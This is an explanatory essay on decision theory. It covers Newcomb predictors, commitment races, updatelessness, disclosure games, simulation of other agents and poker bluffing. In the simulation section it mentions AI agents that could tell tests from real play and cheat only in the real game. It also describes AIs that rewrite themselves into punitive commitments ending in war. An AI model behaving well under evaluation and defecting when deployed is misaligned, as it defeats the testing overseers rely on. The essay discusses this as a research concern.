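*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* analyses two formal versions of Newcomb's problem. The agent looks for a proof that one of its acts would lead to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and performs the first act for which it finds a proof. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do. One of them reasons in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, and the other in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove that Peano arithmetic is reliable.

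| Agent searches | Predictor searches | Agent takes | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC proofs up to a fixed length | All proofs in Peano arithmetic | One box | $1,000,000 |
| All proofs in Peano arithmetic | ZFC proofs up to a fixed length | Both boxes | $1,000 |

In the first version, the agent can prove that the predictor will forecast one box exactly when the agent takes one box. So it can prove that taking one box leads to $1,000,000, and it can't prove that any act leads to more.

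In the second version, the agent can follow the predictor's limited search to the end, and it would take both boxes whatever the result. If the search ended with a full box, the agent would prove that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000. If it ended with an empty box, the best the agent could prove is that taking both leads to $1,000. The predictor can prove all this, so it leaves the box empty.

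The agent with more computing power does worse, but it also has weaker axioms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of computing power. In the second version, the agent can't even prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent. One commenter says it is arguably right to take both boxes in that case, but finds it worrying that the agent can prove that taking one box would get it nothing and can't prove that taking one box would get it the million.

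Agents that search for proofs can choose badly even when nobody is forecasting what they do. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that doing so leads to more money than taking the $10, and otherwise takes the $10. With only a brief search it takes the $10, but if it searches for long enough it takes the $5.

Suppose the agent proved the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". It would then take the $5, and the statement would be true. The part about the $10 would hold because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic a conditional whose first part is false counts as true. The agent's axioms are strong enough to prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, any such statement is provable, so a long enough search will find the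 proof. The agent fails because of how it evaluates acts that it won't perform, and a better theory might correct this. But *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* concedes that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to evaluate such acts, and UDT needs one.

The same paper describes another game of Slepnev's. A person and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The person has heard that the agent is an excellent predictor, so she writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1. It is like a bargainer who sees the other side's demand before naming their own, except that it calculates the demand.

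The paper calls it unsatisfactory that better prediction can harm an agent. The agent could refuse to write less than 5 whatever it predicted. If the person knew this, she would have no reason to write more than 5. But if she didn't know it and wrote 9, both would get nothing.

### Commitment races

The person who writes 9 gains by making her demand without considering what the agent will do. If both sides try this, each has a reason to commit before it has thought much about the other. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this can end in disaster among agents who choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such agents threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they usually give in to credible threats themselves.

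He illustrates the problem with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with the row driver's payoff listed first.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Go straight | 4, 1 | −10, −10 |

A driver who knows that the other will go straight does best to swerve, since swerving gets her 1 and going straight gets her −10. So the first driver to throw her steering wheel out of the window, in full view of the other, can expect to get 4.

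Suppose that a driver thinks that if she waits, the other will commit first and she will have to yield for 1. If she commits to going straight now, and the other swerves with probability p, her expected payoff is:

4p − 10(1 − p) = 14p − 10

This is more than 1 if p is above 11/14, or about 79%. If she is 90% confident that the other will swerve, committing is worth 2.6 to her, so she commits. If she were less pessimistic about waiting and expected it to lead both drivers to swerve, for 3 each, she would commit only if p were above 13/14, or about 93%.

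Now suppose the other driver is in the same position and also 90% confident. Both throw out their steering wheels before seeing the other do so, and both get −10. Each made the best choice given her estimate, but the estimate was wrong.

Either driver might have thought longer about how the other would reason and discovered that the other was going to commit. But each has a motive not to, because a driver who works this out will swerve, and an opponent who foresees that will commit. Thinking about the opponent therefore carries the same risk as watching what he does. Kokotajlo says that "first" and "later" in these commitment races refer to what each agent has learned about the other by the time it commits, not really to clock time, so agents who can predict each other may race without ever having met.

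Agents with no wish to exploit anyone can get into the same trouble. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AIs that each think briefly about game theory and then alter themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. These are two mathematical definitions of a reasonable division, and they can give different results. When the AIs meet many years later, each considers the other a bully, and they end up in all-out war.

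Kokotajlo considers the objection that agents this capable would foresee such an outcome. He replies that they would want to think carefully but would also want to commit before others did, and the second motive would lead them to act before they knew enough. He answers the objection that ruinous threats are rare among people by saying that people can't bind themselves nearly as firmly as a program that can rewrite its own code. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. He once resolved to be updateless and is now glad that he couldn't actually commit to anything.

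Kokotajlo says he holds his claims weakly, and his examples show that a disaster could happen, not that it is likely. The calculation for Chicken also suggests a limit to the race to commit. A driver who expects others to be as hasty as she is will have a low estimate of p, so committing won't be worthwhile. But if everyone held back for this reason, p would rise, and hasty commitment would be worthwhile again.

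### Soto's trade-off

Martín Soto argued in 2024 that an agent has to trade the benefits of learning against the strategic benefits of not responding to what she learns. Letting her choice depend on a fact helps her act well when the fact matters, but anyone who foresees her response can take advantage of it. She can prevent this by not letting her choice depend on the fact, but then she may act on beliefs that are badly wrong. In a game of chicken, for example, a driver who responds to the other driver's move never crashes, but anyone who commits to going straight can make him swerve. If he instead goes straight whatever the other driver does, he never gives way, but he crashes into anyone who does the same.

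Soto argues that she can't avoid the problem by learning everything first and then choosing which facts to use, because the same problem arises for that choice. Suppose she learns that the other driver has committed to going straight. Using this information gets her 1 rather than −10, so she will use it, and an opponent who foresees this has good reason to commit. She can avoid this only if her choice of which facts to use doesn't depend on the facts, which means deciding in advance what to ignore.

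She can avoid the disadvantage if she knows exactly where a fact will matter. She could resolve to pay if Omega ever asks about a particular digit of pi, and use the digit freely for everything else. Or if she needed the digit only for a quiz, she could work it out, answer the question and forget it. But Soto argues that agents seldom know which situations they will face, or even which facts they might come across.

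Yudkowsky claimed that an updateless agent need never stay ignorant. Soto replied that he completely agreed such an agent can learn new facts, and granted that describing her as "scared" of them was perhaps unfair. He said the trade-off is over which facts she lets her actions depend on. No rule gives the best choice for every agent, because that choice depends on what each agent believed about the others before she learned anything. Agents with different priors can each follow the policy that looks best to them and still end up in conflict.

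Yudkowsky's claim is right by the agent's own prior, as long as others respond only to her policy. But her prior may still be inaccurate. The drivers who crash each chose the policy that was best by their own prior, and neither had read the other's policy first.

The two also disagree about how well very capable agents would coordinate. Soto takes Yudkowsky to think that superintelligent AIs would be smart enough to avoid such conflicts. Soto answers that greater intelligence helps with tasks whose difficulty stays fixed, such as beating a human at Go, but doesn't make it easier to beat a copy of oneself. He thinks bargaining is more like playing against a copy, because as agents get better at finding agreements, they also get better at finding ways to take a larger share. This is only an analogy, and Soto allows that the ability to cooperate might grow faster than the ability to exploit.

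### Ways to avoid a race

Some defenders of UDT think commitment races come from faulty reasoning, because a sound agent wouldn't treat accurate information about others as a hazard. An updateless driver can find out everything about her opponent and still go straight if he has committed to going straight in order to make her yield. If he can read this policy beforehand, he will expect −10 from committing rather than 4, so he has no reason to hurry. She has no reason to hurry either, since nothing she learns will make her give way.

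Resisting bullies works when agents can read each other's policies and agree about what counts as bullying. It doesn't help against an opponent who commits without reading the other agent's policy. Kokotajlo's two AIs fight because each resists what it sees as bullying. An observer may also find it hard to distinguish a driver who goes straight only against bullies from one who always goes straight.

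Another proposal is for an agent to let calculations change her choice but remain updateless about observations. She never has to avoid thinking about her opponents for fear of what she will conclude, which removes one of the main causes of commitment races. She still takes one box in the ordinary and transparent versions of Newcomb's problem. But she gives up the $4,950 that Omega's offer about pi was worth before she did the calculation, and she gets $1,000 in Newcomb's problem if she can simulate her predictor.

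The reader who suggested this to Soto accepted such losses because these situations are probably rare and an agent who saw one coming could bind herself in advance. Soto answered that the agent would have to decide how to bind herself before she had thought much about anything, so she might do it badly. He also doubted that there is a sharp line between calculating and observing, or that other agents would all draw it in the same place. If some of them still refused to respond to what they could calculate about her, they could exploit her willingness to respond to what she calculates about them.

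A third approach lets an agent revise the prior from which she judges her policies. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider agents who haven't thought of some possibility, and so haven't given it any probability. A closed-minded updateless agent keeps to her original plan when she thinks of such a possibility. An open-minded one asks what prior she should have had at the start if she had thought of it. She then follows the best policy by that prior, among those consistent with what she has already done.

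They illustrate this with a game of Chicken in which Alice faces a predictor who moves first. She gets 0 if she goes straight and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves after the predictor goes straight, and −10 if they crash. At first she thinks every predictor forecasts her policy and responds sensibly to it. Given this belief, her best policy is to go straight whatever the predictor does, because the predictor will foresee this and swerve.

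But the predictor goes straight, and it occurs to Alice that some predictors might be "crazy" and go straight regardless of her policy. If she now thinks she should have given this probability c, always going straight is worth −10c and swerving when the predictor goes straight is worth −1, so she should swerve if c is above 1/10. If she thinks she should have considered crazy and normal predictors equally likely, going straight is worth −5. An open-minded Alice therefore swerves, while a closed-minded Alice keeps going straight and crashes if the predictor is crazy.

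However, a normal predictor can exploit her open-mindedness. It can go straight because it knows this will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve. She then gets −1, but would have got 0 against the same predictor had she been closed-minded. Macé and colleagues also define a version of open-mindedness that reverts to the original plan whenever revising it would leave the agent open to exploitation. They show that in some problems no policy can be both unexploitable and best by the revised prior, and they prefer being best by the revised prior.

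Alice can thus correct a serious mistake in her original view of the world, but others can sometimes make her worse off by giving her something new to think about. Macé and colleagues leave open how she should choose the revised prior, and whether she might at some point prefer to become closed-minded. She might, for instance, if others find a closed-minded agent easier to predict and so take her commitments more seriously. Open-minded updatelessness isn't reflectively consistent in circumstances where she would prefer this.

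Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) begins with a case that casts doubt on fixed priors. Omega carries out a counterfactual mugging, and the agent pays $100. A week later, Omega asks again, based on the same coin toss. Her prior for that toss is still 50%, so she pays again for the same reason. If Omega came every week, she would keep paying, even though she already knew how the coin had landed. By her prior this is a good policy, because she would have gained far more each week had the coin landed the other way. But if she was wrong to think the coin was fair, she cannot correct the mistake with a fixed prior, and it costs her another $100 every week.

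Agents could also change how they make commitments. The simplest way is to make them conditional, such as "if the other driver committed before me, I will swerve". This works in Chicken, but in more complicated situations an agent would have to know in advance every commitment others might make and which ones would conflict with her own.

A proposed protocol called Boomerang deals with this by making every commitment provisional for a fixed period. Both drivers register their commitments with a shared system that records the times. Before her period ends, each driver submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw her commitment, which the system opens only after the period ends. The driver who committed later can make her decision depend on the earlier driver's, but not the other way round. Anyone who learns a driver's decision before it is opened can cancel that driver's commitment, which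 discourages her from revealing the decision to put pressure on the other driver.

Suppose the first driver commits after one second to going straight, and the second does the same a second later, before hearing about the first commitment. In an ordinary race they would crash. Under the protocol, the second driver can submit the decision "withdraw my commitment unless the other driver withdraws hers". If the first driver keeps hers, she gets 4 and the second driver gets 1, instead of −10 each.

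The provisional period also gives them time to find a better agreement. If both swerved, their payoffs would total 6 rather than 5. If payoffs can be transferred, the second driver could offer the first 1.5 to swerve as well, leaving the first with 4.5 and the second with 1.5. An extra rule lets the first driver make her withdrawal conditional on the second keeping this offer, so she can give up her advantage without relying on trust.

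Ideally, agents would look for such agreements before they started racing. Soto's example is "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how agents bargain that leave none of them worse off than they would otherwise be. He thinks even an agent about to make a hasty commitment could probably learn about these safely. The Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on them in April 2026.

Boomerang prevents a crash between drivers who use it sensibly, but it still rewards whoever commits first. A driver who wants a reputation for ruthlessness may keep her commitment even when she knows she was second. The protocol also needs a shared system that agents find more convenient or more credible than committing elsewhere, which its inventor considers the hardest part. It doesn't help agents who know each other only through prediction, because they have no common record of who committed first.

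## Does an agent gain by hiding what it knows or what it will do?

An agent gains by hiding her policy only if others would treat her worse if they knew it. In the game of Chicken, a driver who means to swerve would rather the other driver didn't know. If she instead throws her steering wheel out of the window, she gains only if he sees her do it.

Hiding facts about the world, by contrast, can help an agent whatever decision theory it follows. If a city has a gap in its wall, the defenders gain by hiding it because an attacker could use it. A UDT agent doesn't need to hide facts from herself as long as others respond only to her policy, but she has the same reasons as anyone else to hide them from other people.

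Some facts about an agent matter to others only because they help predict what that agent will do. Suppose a painting is worth $500 to a buyer and $300 to its owner. If the owner learns what it is worth to her and expects her to accept any price that leaves her a gain, he will ask for $499. But if he can also see that her policy is to refuse any price above $400, learning the $500 figure doesn't help him, so she doesn't need to hide it. By contrast, a gap in a city's wall is a weakness whatever policy the defender adopts, although a visible threat of retaliation might deter some attackers.

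### Parfit's hitchhiker

Parfit's stranded traveller does better if the driver can tell what he will do. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, the driver will take him to the city if he agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She can't enforce the agreement, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. For him, dying in the desert would be as bad as losing $1,000,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this is the transparent Newcomb problem in another form, with reaching the city in place of seeing a full box. CDT and EDT travellers wouldn't pay once they arrived, so they can't honestly promise to, and the driver will almost certainly leave them behind. An FDT traveller would pay. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that some philosophers who would take both boxes would still pay the driver, because cheating someone who has saved your life seems like a betrayal.

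The driver doesn't need to be nearly this accurate. Suppose she predicts correctly with probability q whether a traveller would pay, and picks him up only if she predicts that he would. If rescue is worth L to him and the payment costs him c, the two policies have the following values.

Paying: q × (L − c)

Not paying: (1 − q) × L

Paying is the better policy when the first is larger, which is when:

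q > L / (2L − c)

| Payment, if rescue is worth $1,000,000 | Accuracy above which paying is better |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 50.03% |
| $100,000 | 52.6% |
| $500,000 | 66.7% |
| $900,000 | 90.9% |
| $990,000 | 99.01% |

When the payment is small, being a payer is worthwhile even if the driver predicts barely better than a coin toss. As the payment approaches the value of rescue, she has to be almost infallible for it to stay worthwhile. With 99% accuracy and a payment of $1,000, a payer can expect $989,010 and a non-payer $10,000.

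A payer does better the more accurately she reads him, and a non-payer does worse. A non-payer would therefore like to hide his policy. If he could reduce her reading to a coin toss, he would expect $500,000. But this assumes that she still picks up half of the people she can't read. If she notices that he has made himself unreadable, she has good reason to drive on. (He might instead convince himself, wrongly, that he will pay, but then he misleads her rather than merely keeping something from her.)

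### Gauthier's translucent agents

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier calls people "translucent" if others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but not with certainty. He compares a straightforward maximiser, who cheats whenever it benefits her, with a constrained maximiser, who cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, even when she could gain by cheating them. McClennen (2009), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, summarises Gauthier's conclusion that, under certain conditions, it is rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme rather than to choose whatever maximises one's own utility.

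The conditions depend on how well people can read each other. Suppose two people play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A share r of the population are constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. When one of them meets a straightforward maximiser, she mistakes him for a cooperator with probability e, and cooperates while he defects. In all other cases, both players get 1.

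Constrained: 1 + rp − (1 − r)e

Straightforward: 1 + 2re

Constrained maximisation does better when p/e is greater than 1 + 1/r, where p is the chance that constrained maximisers recognise each other, e is the chance that they fall for a cheat, and r is their share of the population. They have to recognise each other more than three times as often as they fall for a cheat if they make up half the population, and more than eleven times as often if they make up only a tenth.

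The hitchhiker needs much less. He does better as a payer if the driver's chance of picking up a payer, divided by her chance of picking up a non-payer, is greater than L/(L − c). With a payment of $1,000, this threshold is only 1.001. How many other travellers would pay doesn't matter to him. He pays only after she has rescued him, so if she mistakes a non-payer for a payer, the loss is hers.

It is disputed whether straightforward or constrained maximisation would be the best disposition even for people who can read each other perfectly. *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* (Sobel, 2020) examines an argument for each. Gauthier rejects the one for straightforward maximisation and endorses the other.

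The hitchhiker calculation also assumes that the driver always acts on her reading. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) observes that predictors in the literature on Newcomb's problem generally follow a fixed rule like this rather than pursue their own aims. Suppose that only 1% of travellers would pay, and that giving a lift costs the driver $600. With 99% accuracy, only half of the people she reads as payers would pay, because the non-payers she misreads are as numerous as the payers she reads correctly. She can expect only $500 from someone she reads as a payer, so she leaves everyone in the desert, and the payers gain nothing from their policy.

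*Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) reaches a more general result of this kind. The player who moves first often has an advantage because the other player sees her move and has to adapt to it. The paper shows that even slight noise in the second player's observation eliminates this advantage. If he is already sure what she has done, he will attribute a surprising observation to error. An imperfectly readable policy is therefore useful only if others give weight to what they read.

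### Schelling's kidnapper

Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that she will inform on him. Both want a way to bind her to silence. She can confess to something he could use to blackmail her or, if she has done nothing of the kind, she might do it in front of him. Schelling uses the case to show that a binding promise can be both valuable and hard to make. A company likewise benefits from its "right" to be sued, because people hesitate to lend to a company they can't take to court.

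If the prisoner had never seen the kidnapper's face or learned anything else about him, he could release her without a promise of silence. Whether this ignorance helps her depends on how well he can predict what she would do. Once free, a CDT prisoner who would rather see him caught will inform on him. A UDT prisoner will stay silent if that policy raises her chance of release enough. If he can predict this perfectly, seeing his face does the UDT prisoner no harm. But if he can't tell her from a prisoner who would talk, her disposition to stay silent won't get her released. She then has reason to keep a blindfold on throughout, and he has to know that she never looked.

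*Bayesian Elicitation* (2019) proves a similar result for a class of games in which one player sends a message and the other responds. If the receiver has only two possible responses, she does as well by limiting in advance how much she will see as by committing to a way of responding. The paper calls this "Opacity Equals Commitment". The prisoner's game isn't quite the same, but she too can only talk or stay silent, and a blindfold can replace a promise she can't make.

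### Death in Damascus

Sometimes an agent gains by making her choice unpredictable, even to someone who knows her policy. In a story that Gibbard and Harper popularized among philosophers, Death is surprised to meet a man in Damascus, because their appointment is in Aleppo. Death tells the man that he is coming for him tomorrow, but not where. The man flees to Aleppo, and Death finds him there.

Yudkowsky and Soares turn the story into a decision problem. Death perfectly predicts where the man will be and writes the place in his appointment book. The man values survival at $1,000,000, and fleeing costs $1,000. An FDT agent stays in Damascus because Death will be wherever he goes, and staying saves the $1,000.

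Now suppose someone offers the man a truly random coin for $1, and even Death can't predict how it will land. If he tosses it to choose the city, he has a 50% chance of survival and a 50% chance of paying for the journey. This is worth $499,500 more than certain death in Damascus, so an FDT or EDT agent buys the coin. He doesn't have to hide his policy, because even if Death knows he will toss the coin, neither of them knows where he will go until it lands.

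A CDT agent wants to survive just as much but won't pay the $1 for the coin. He treats Death's location as fixed, so whichever city he expects to be in, the other seems safer, as with Gallow's two coins. Joyce's proposal for CDT lets him settle on a belief at which neither city looks better, in this case a 50.05% chance that he stays in Damascus. He then thinks he has about an even chance of survival in either city. He expects no better odds from the coin, so he turns it down, even though he knows that Death will certainly find him without it.

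Gibbard and Harper accept that CDT is unstable in this case. In their view, whichever city the man chooses will be the wrong one, since he would have lived if he had gone to the other. This may explain why he can't settle on a city, but it is a poor reason to refuse the coin. The timing matters, as it does in Newcomb's problem. Before Death makes his forecast, a CDT agent would pay up to $499,500 for the coin, because buying it then would force Death to guess.

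### What silence gives away

A person who hides something may reveal it by staying silent. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) traces this argument to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. Suppose a used car is equally likely to be worth $1,000, $2,000 and so on up to $10,000. Each seller knows what her car is worth and can prove it for free. Buyers pay what they expect a car to be worth.

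If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, $5,500. Anyone with a car worth $6,000 or more would do better to prove it. The remaining cars are worth $3,000 on average, so the sellers of the $4,000 and $5,000 cars prove their cars' value too. The average then falls to $2,000, the seller of the $3,000 car does the same, and so on, until only the seller of the $1,000 car has no reason to prove its value. Economists call this unravelling. Buyers end up paying what they would if they could see every car's value.

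The same reasoning applies to a clerk who knows the combination to the safe and stays silent to protect herself. If clerks who don't know it can easily prove that they don't, robbers will assume that a silent clerk knows it. The reasoning also applies to policies: if travellers who would pay for a lift could prove it, drivers would assume that a silent traveller wouldn't pay.

Sellers may stay silent if proving the truth costs money. If proof costs $2,000, sellers with cars worth up to $4,000 can all stay silent. Buyers pay them the cars' average value of $2,500, while even the seller of a $4,000 car would have only $2,000 left after paying for proof. DiGiovanni and Clifton credit this exception to Grossman and Hart (1980) and Jovanovic (1982).

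Buyers also learn less from silence if they aren't sure that the seller could prove anything, a case studied by Dye (1985) and Shin (1994). Suppose proof is free but half of sellers can't provide it. Buyers will then pay about $4,640 for a silent seller's car, because she may have no proof. A seller who can prove that her car is worth $4,000 or less therefore gains by hiding the proof.

This gives a seller a motive not to learn her car's condition. If she never has it inspected, she has nothing to withhold, but this helps her only if buyers believe that she didn't look. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), a sender starts with no information and privately chooses what evidence to look for. The person she wants to persuade therefore can't assume that she looked for the evidence she was expected to, or that she revealed everything she found.

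Secrecy sometimes protects people only if it is compulsory. Schelling notes that the mandatory secret ballot is a nuisance to a voter who wants to sell her vote, but protects one who fears coercion. If voters could prove how they voted, an employer could demand proof and treat a refusal as a vote against his candidate.

A readable policy can also prevent unravelling. Suppose proof costs $2,000, and a UDT seller chooses her policy before she learns what her car is worth. If buyers can read in her policy that she never proves anything, they learn nothing from her silence, so they pay her $5,500. If she decided only after learning the car's value, as in the market above, she would average $4,300, because she would pay for proof in six cases out of ten. But if her car is worth $10,000, her policy makes her accept $5,500 when she could make $8,000 by proving its value. Like the agent who pays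 Omega, she accepts a loss in one case because her policy is better on average. If proof were free, she would average $5,500 either way and have no reason to commit to silence.

Some people would rather not have everything about them known, even if they have nothing bad to hide. If an employer learns the lowest pay a worker would accept, he will offer her no more than that. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies people in this position who can show verifiable evidence. Under some technical conditions, nearly every payoff that any arrangement for passing on information could give them is also possible in equilibrium, without their committing to an arrangement in advance. But in some equilibria they may do worse than if they couldn't disclose evidence at all.

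### Disclosure on conditions

People may also withhold a helpful fact because they can't reveal it without revealing a harmful one. DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate this with a case adapted from Slantchev and Tarar (2011). Country 1 offers country 2 a share of disputed territory, and if country 2 refuses, they go to war. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong or weak, or which of two places is country 2's weak point. If country 2 lets inspectors assess its army, they will also find the weak point.

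Suppose the territory is worth 100, each side loses 10 if they fight, and country 2 would win a war with probability 80% if it is strong and 40% if it is weak. Country 2 therefore expects 70 from a war if strong and 30 if weak. Country 1 thinks there is a 20% chance that country 2 is strong. If country 1 offers 30, a weak country 2 accepts and a strong one fights, so country 1 expects 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 10 = 58. If it offers 70, it avoids war but keeps only 30. Country 1 therefore offers 30, which leads to war if country 2 is strong.

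A strong country 2 could get an offer of 70 without fighting by letting the inspectors in, but they would also reveal its weak point. Suppose a surprise attack there would reduce country 2's payoff by 30. Country 1 wouldn't attack without knowing where the weak point is, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. Once it knows, it will attack, leaving country 2 with 40. Country 2 expects 70 from a war if it keeps the inspectors out, so it refuses them. Its silence doesn't unravel, even though country 1 would have believed the inspectors.

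Both countries would do better if country 2 could make its disclosure conditional. Before acting, each country would submit a commitment that can depend on the other's. Country 2 could then commit to letting the inspectors in only if country 1 has committed to offering 80 to a strong country 2 and to not attacking the weak point. If country 2 is strong, it would get 80 rather than 70, and country 1 would get 20 rather than 10.

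DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, with such commitments, players can achieve any feasible payoffs in equilibrium as long as each player, given what she privately knows, gets at least as much as she could secure if all the others tried to punish her. These include all the payoffs meeting this condition that can't be improved for one player without making another worse off. The proof assumes that commitments are binding, that each can depend on the others, and that nobody can fake a disclosure. It also assumes that the players start with the same prior and can coordinate using a random signal they all trust.

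The arrangement still involves concealment. If everyone submits the agreed commitment, they all share their information and act on it. If someone doesn't, the others share their information among themselves, hide it from her and punish her. In general, the punishment is sure to work only if she doesn't know what they know.

Computer programs can come close to this by running one another to check what each would do. To prevent an endless loop, each program has a small probability of unconditionally disclosing its information and cooperating. A cheat can exploit this, but if the probability is 1%, it can gain at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game.

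A program's source code may contain the information the program is supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest letting copies of the agents inspect each other inside a secure box, which deletes its contents if a copy tries to pass on anything that another agent's commitment withholds. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that requiring agents to reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical, and that the agents' ways of making commitments may be incompatible. The theorem also allows many equilibria, so two countries that commit to different divisions could end up punishing each other, like Kokotajlo's two AIs.

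### When one side can simulate the other

In many cases only one side can inspect the other. Kovařík and colleagues imagine that Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting an AI from the company Bobble manage it. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which she and Bobble share equally. But Bobble may have instructed it to steal all $150,000. Alice has no way to check, so she declines. Bobble then shares part of the AI's source code, so she can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI and find out what it will do.

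There is now an equilibrium in which Bobble cheats 7% of the time, and Alice simulates the AI with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts it blindly.

Alice, if she simulates: 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000 = $16,250

Alice, if she trusts blindly: 0.93 × $25,000 − 0.07 × $100,000 = $16,250

Bobble, if it cooperates: $25,000

Bobble, if it cheats: 1/6 × $150,000 = $25,000

Alice and Bobble both do better than if Alice had walked away. Bobble can't be completely honest in equilibrium, because Alice would then stop paying for simulations, and Bobble would have reason to cheat. If simulations become cheaper, Bobble cheats less often, but Alice doesn't simulate more often. There is still an equilibrium in which Bobble usually cheats and Alice walks away.

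Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can help both sides whenever lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation. They define such games as those in which both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the simulated player could openly commit to an act. If simulation is cheap enough, there is then an equilibrium that is better for both than any equilibrium without it. (The proof also requires that whenever the simulator has several equally good replies, the simulated player doesn't care which one she chooses.)

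In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player can never gain from being simulated. Suppose each player picks a whole number from 1 to 10. The simulated player loses 1 if the numbers match and wins 1 if they don't. By picking at random, he can expect to win 0.8. Knowing only that he picks at random wouldn't help the simulator, but Kovařík and colleagues assume that a simulation reveals his actual number. If she can simulate him for free, she matches it every time and he loses 1. He could still expect to win 0.8 if he picked using a random device that the simulation couldn't predict.

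Simulation can also leave both players worse off. In another of their examples, a woman and a man could start a business that would be worth 100 to each of them. He would then protect their profits with a four-letter password. She would have one chance in 456,976 of guessing it, and a wrong guess would send her to prison, so she wouldn't try. But if she could simulate him choosing the password with little effort, she would steal the money. He foresees this and refuses to start the business. Both would prefer that she couldn't simulate him. Even if she intended not to steal, that would reassure him only if he could read her intentions.

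The simulator can lose even when the simulated player gains. In the next game, she chooses U or D and he chooses L or R. Her payoff is listed first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| D | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, L is better for him whatever she does, so she chooses D and gets 2, while he gets 1. If she can simulate him for free, he can choose R, knowing that she will see this and reply with U. He then gets 2 and she gets 1. She would therefore rather be unable to simulate him, like the bargainer who commits herself not to see the other side's demand.

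This result depends on the simulator always making her best reply to what she sees. If she followed UDT and he could read her policy, she could play D whatever the simulation showed. He would then choose L, since R would get him nothing. If he couldn't read her policy, he might still choose R, hoping she would give way.

Kovařík and colleagues also assume that the simulated agent can't tell a simulation from the real game. They warn that this may be hard to ensure as AI agents become more capable, and that a company like Bobble might supply fake source code. DiGiovanni and Clifton withhold from their programs the number of simulation layers they are in, because a program with this information could cooperate in every simulation and cheat only in the real game.

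## Does an agent gain by misrepresenting what it knows?

An agent can gain by sending misleading signals even when everyone knows how often it sends them. So an agent may have reason to mislead others even if they can read its policy and it has no wish to decide differently.

### A one-card poker game

Two players each put $1 into a pot. One of them draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and looks at it without showing her opponent. A high card wins and a low card loses. She can check, which ends the hand, or bet another $1. If she bets, he can fold and let her take the pot, or he can call by adding $1, and then the card decides who wins. This game is a case of Basic Endgame, which Ferguson and Ferguson solve in *The Endgame in Poker* for any ante, bet and chance of a high card.

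She should always bet on a high card, because betting wins her at least the $1 she would get by checking. Her only choice is therefore q, the share of low cards on which she bluffs. Her average winnings per hand depend on how he responds to a bet.

He always folds: ½ × 1 + ½ × [q × 1 − (1 − q) × 1] = q

He always calls: ½ × 2 + ½ × [−q × 2 − (1 − q) × 1] = (1 − q)/2

An opponent who knows q will choose whichever response leaves her with less.

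| Share of low cards she bets on | If he folds | If he calls | What she gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0.50 | $0 |
| One in three | $0.33 | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| Two in three | $0.67 | $0.17 | $0.17 |
| All | $1 | $0 | $0 |

If she never bluffs, he knows every bet means a high card, so he folds. She wins $1 with each high card, loses $1 with each low one, and breaks even. If she also bets on one low card in three, a bet means a high card three times in four. Compared with folding, calling then loses him $1 three times in four and gains him $3 one time in four, so he does equally well either way. She averages at least 33 cents a hand whatever he does.

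She earns this money on her high cards. Because she sometimes bluffs, he can't safely fold every time she bets, and in Ferguson and Ferguson's solution he folds to one bet in three. Her high cards then bring in $1.67 on average instead of $1. A bluff wins $1 a third of the time and loses $2 the rest of the time, for an average loss of $1, which is what she would lose by checking.

He can know how often she bluffs without knowing when she is bluffing. Ferguson and Ferguson mention "tells", the mannerisms and hesitations by which players unknowingly give away their cards. If he could spot every bluff, he would call only the bluffs. Bluffing on one low card in three would then lose her an average of 17 cents a hand, so she would do better never to bluff.

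A CDT player with a low card is indifferent between bluffing and checking against an opponent who folds a third of the time, so she has no reason to bluff at any particular rate. If she knows he will call, she checks. A UDT player chooses a bluffing rate as part of her policy and keeps to it, even if her opponent has read the policy and decided to call every bet.

### When talk is cheap

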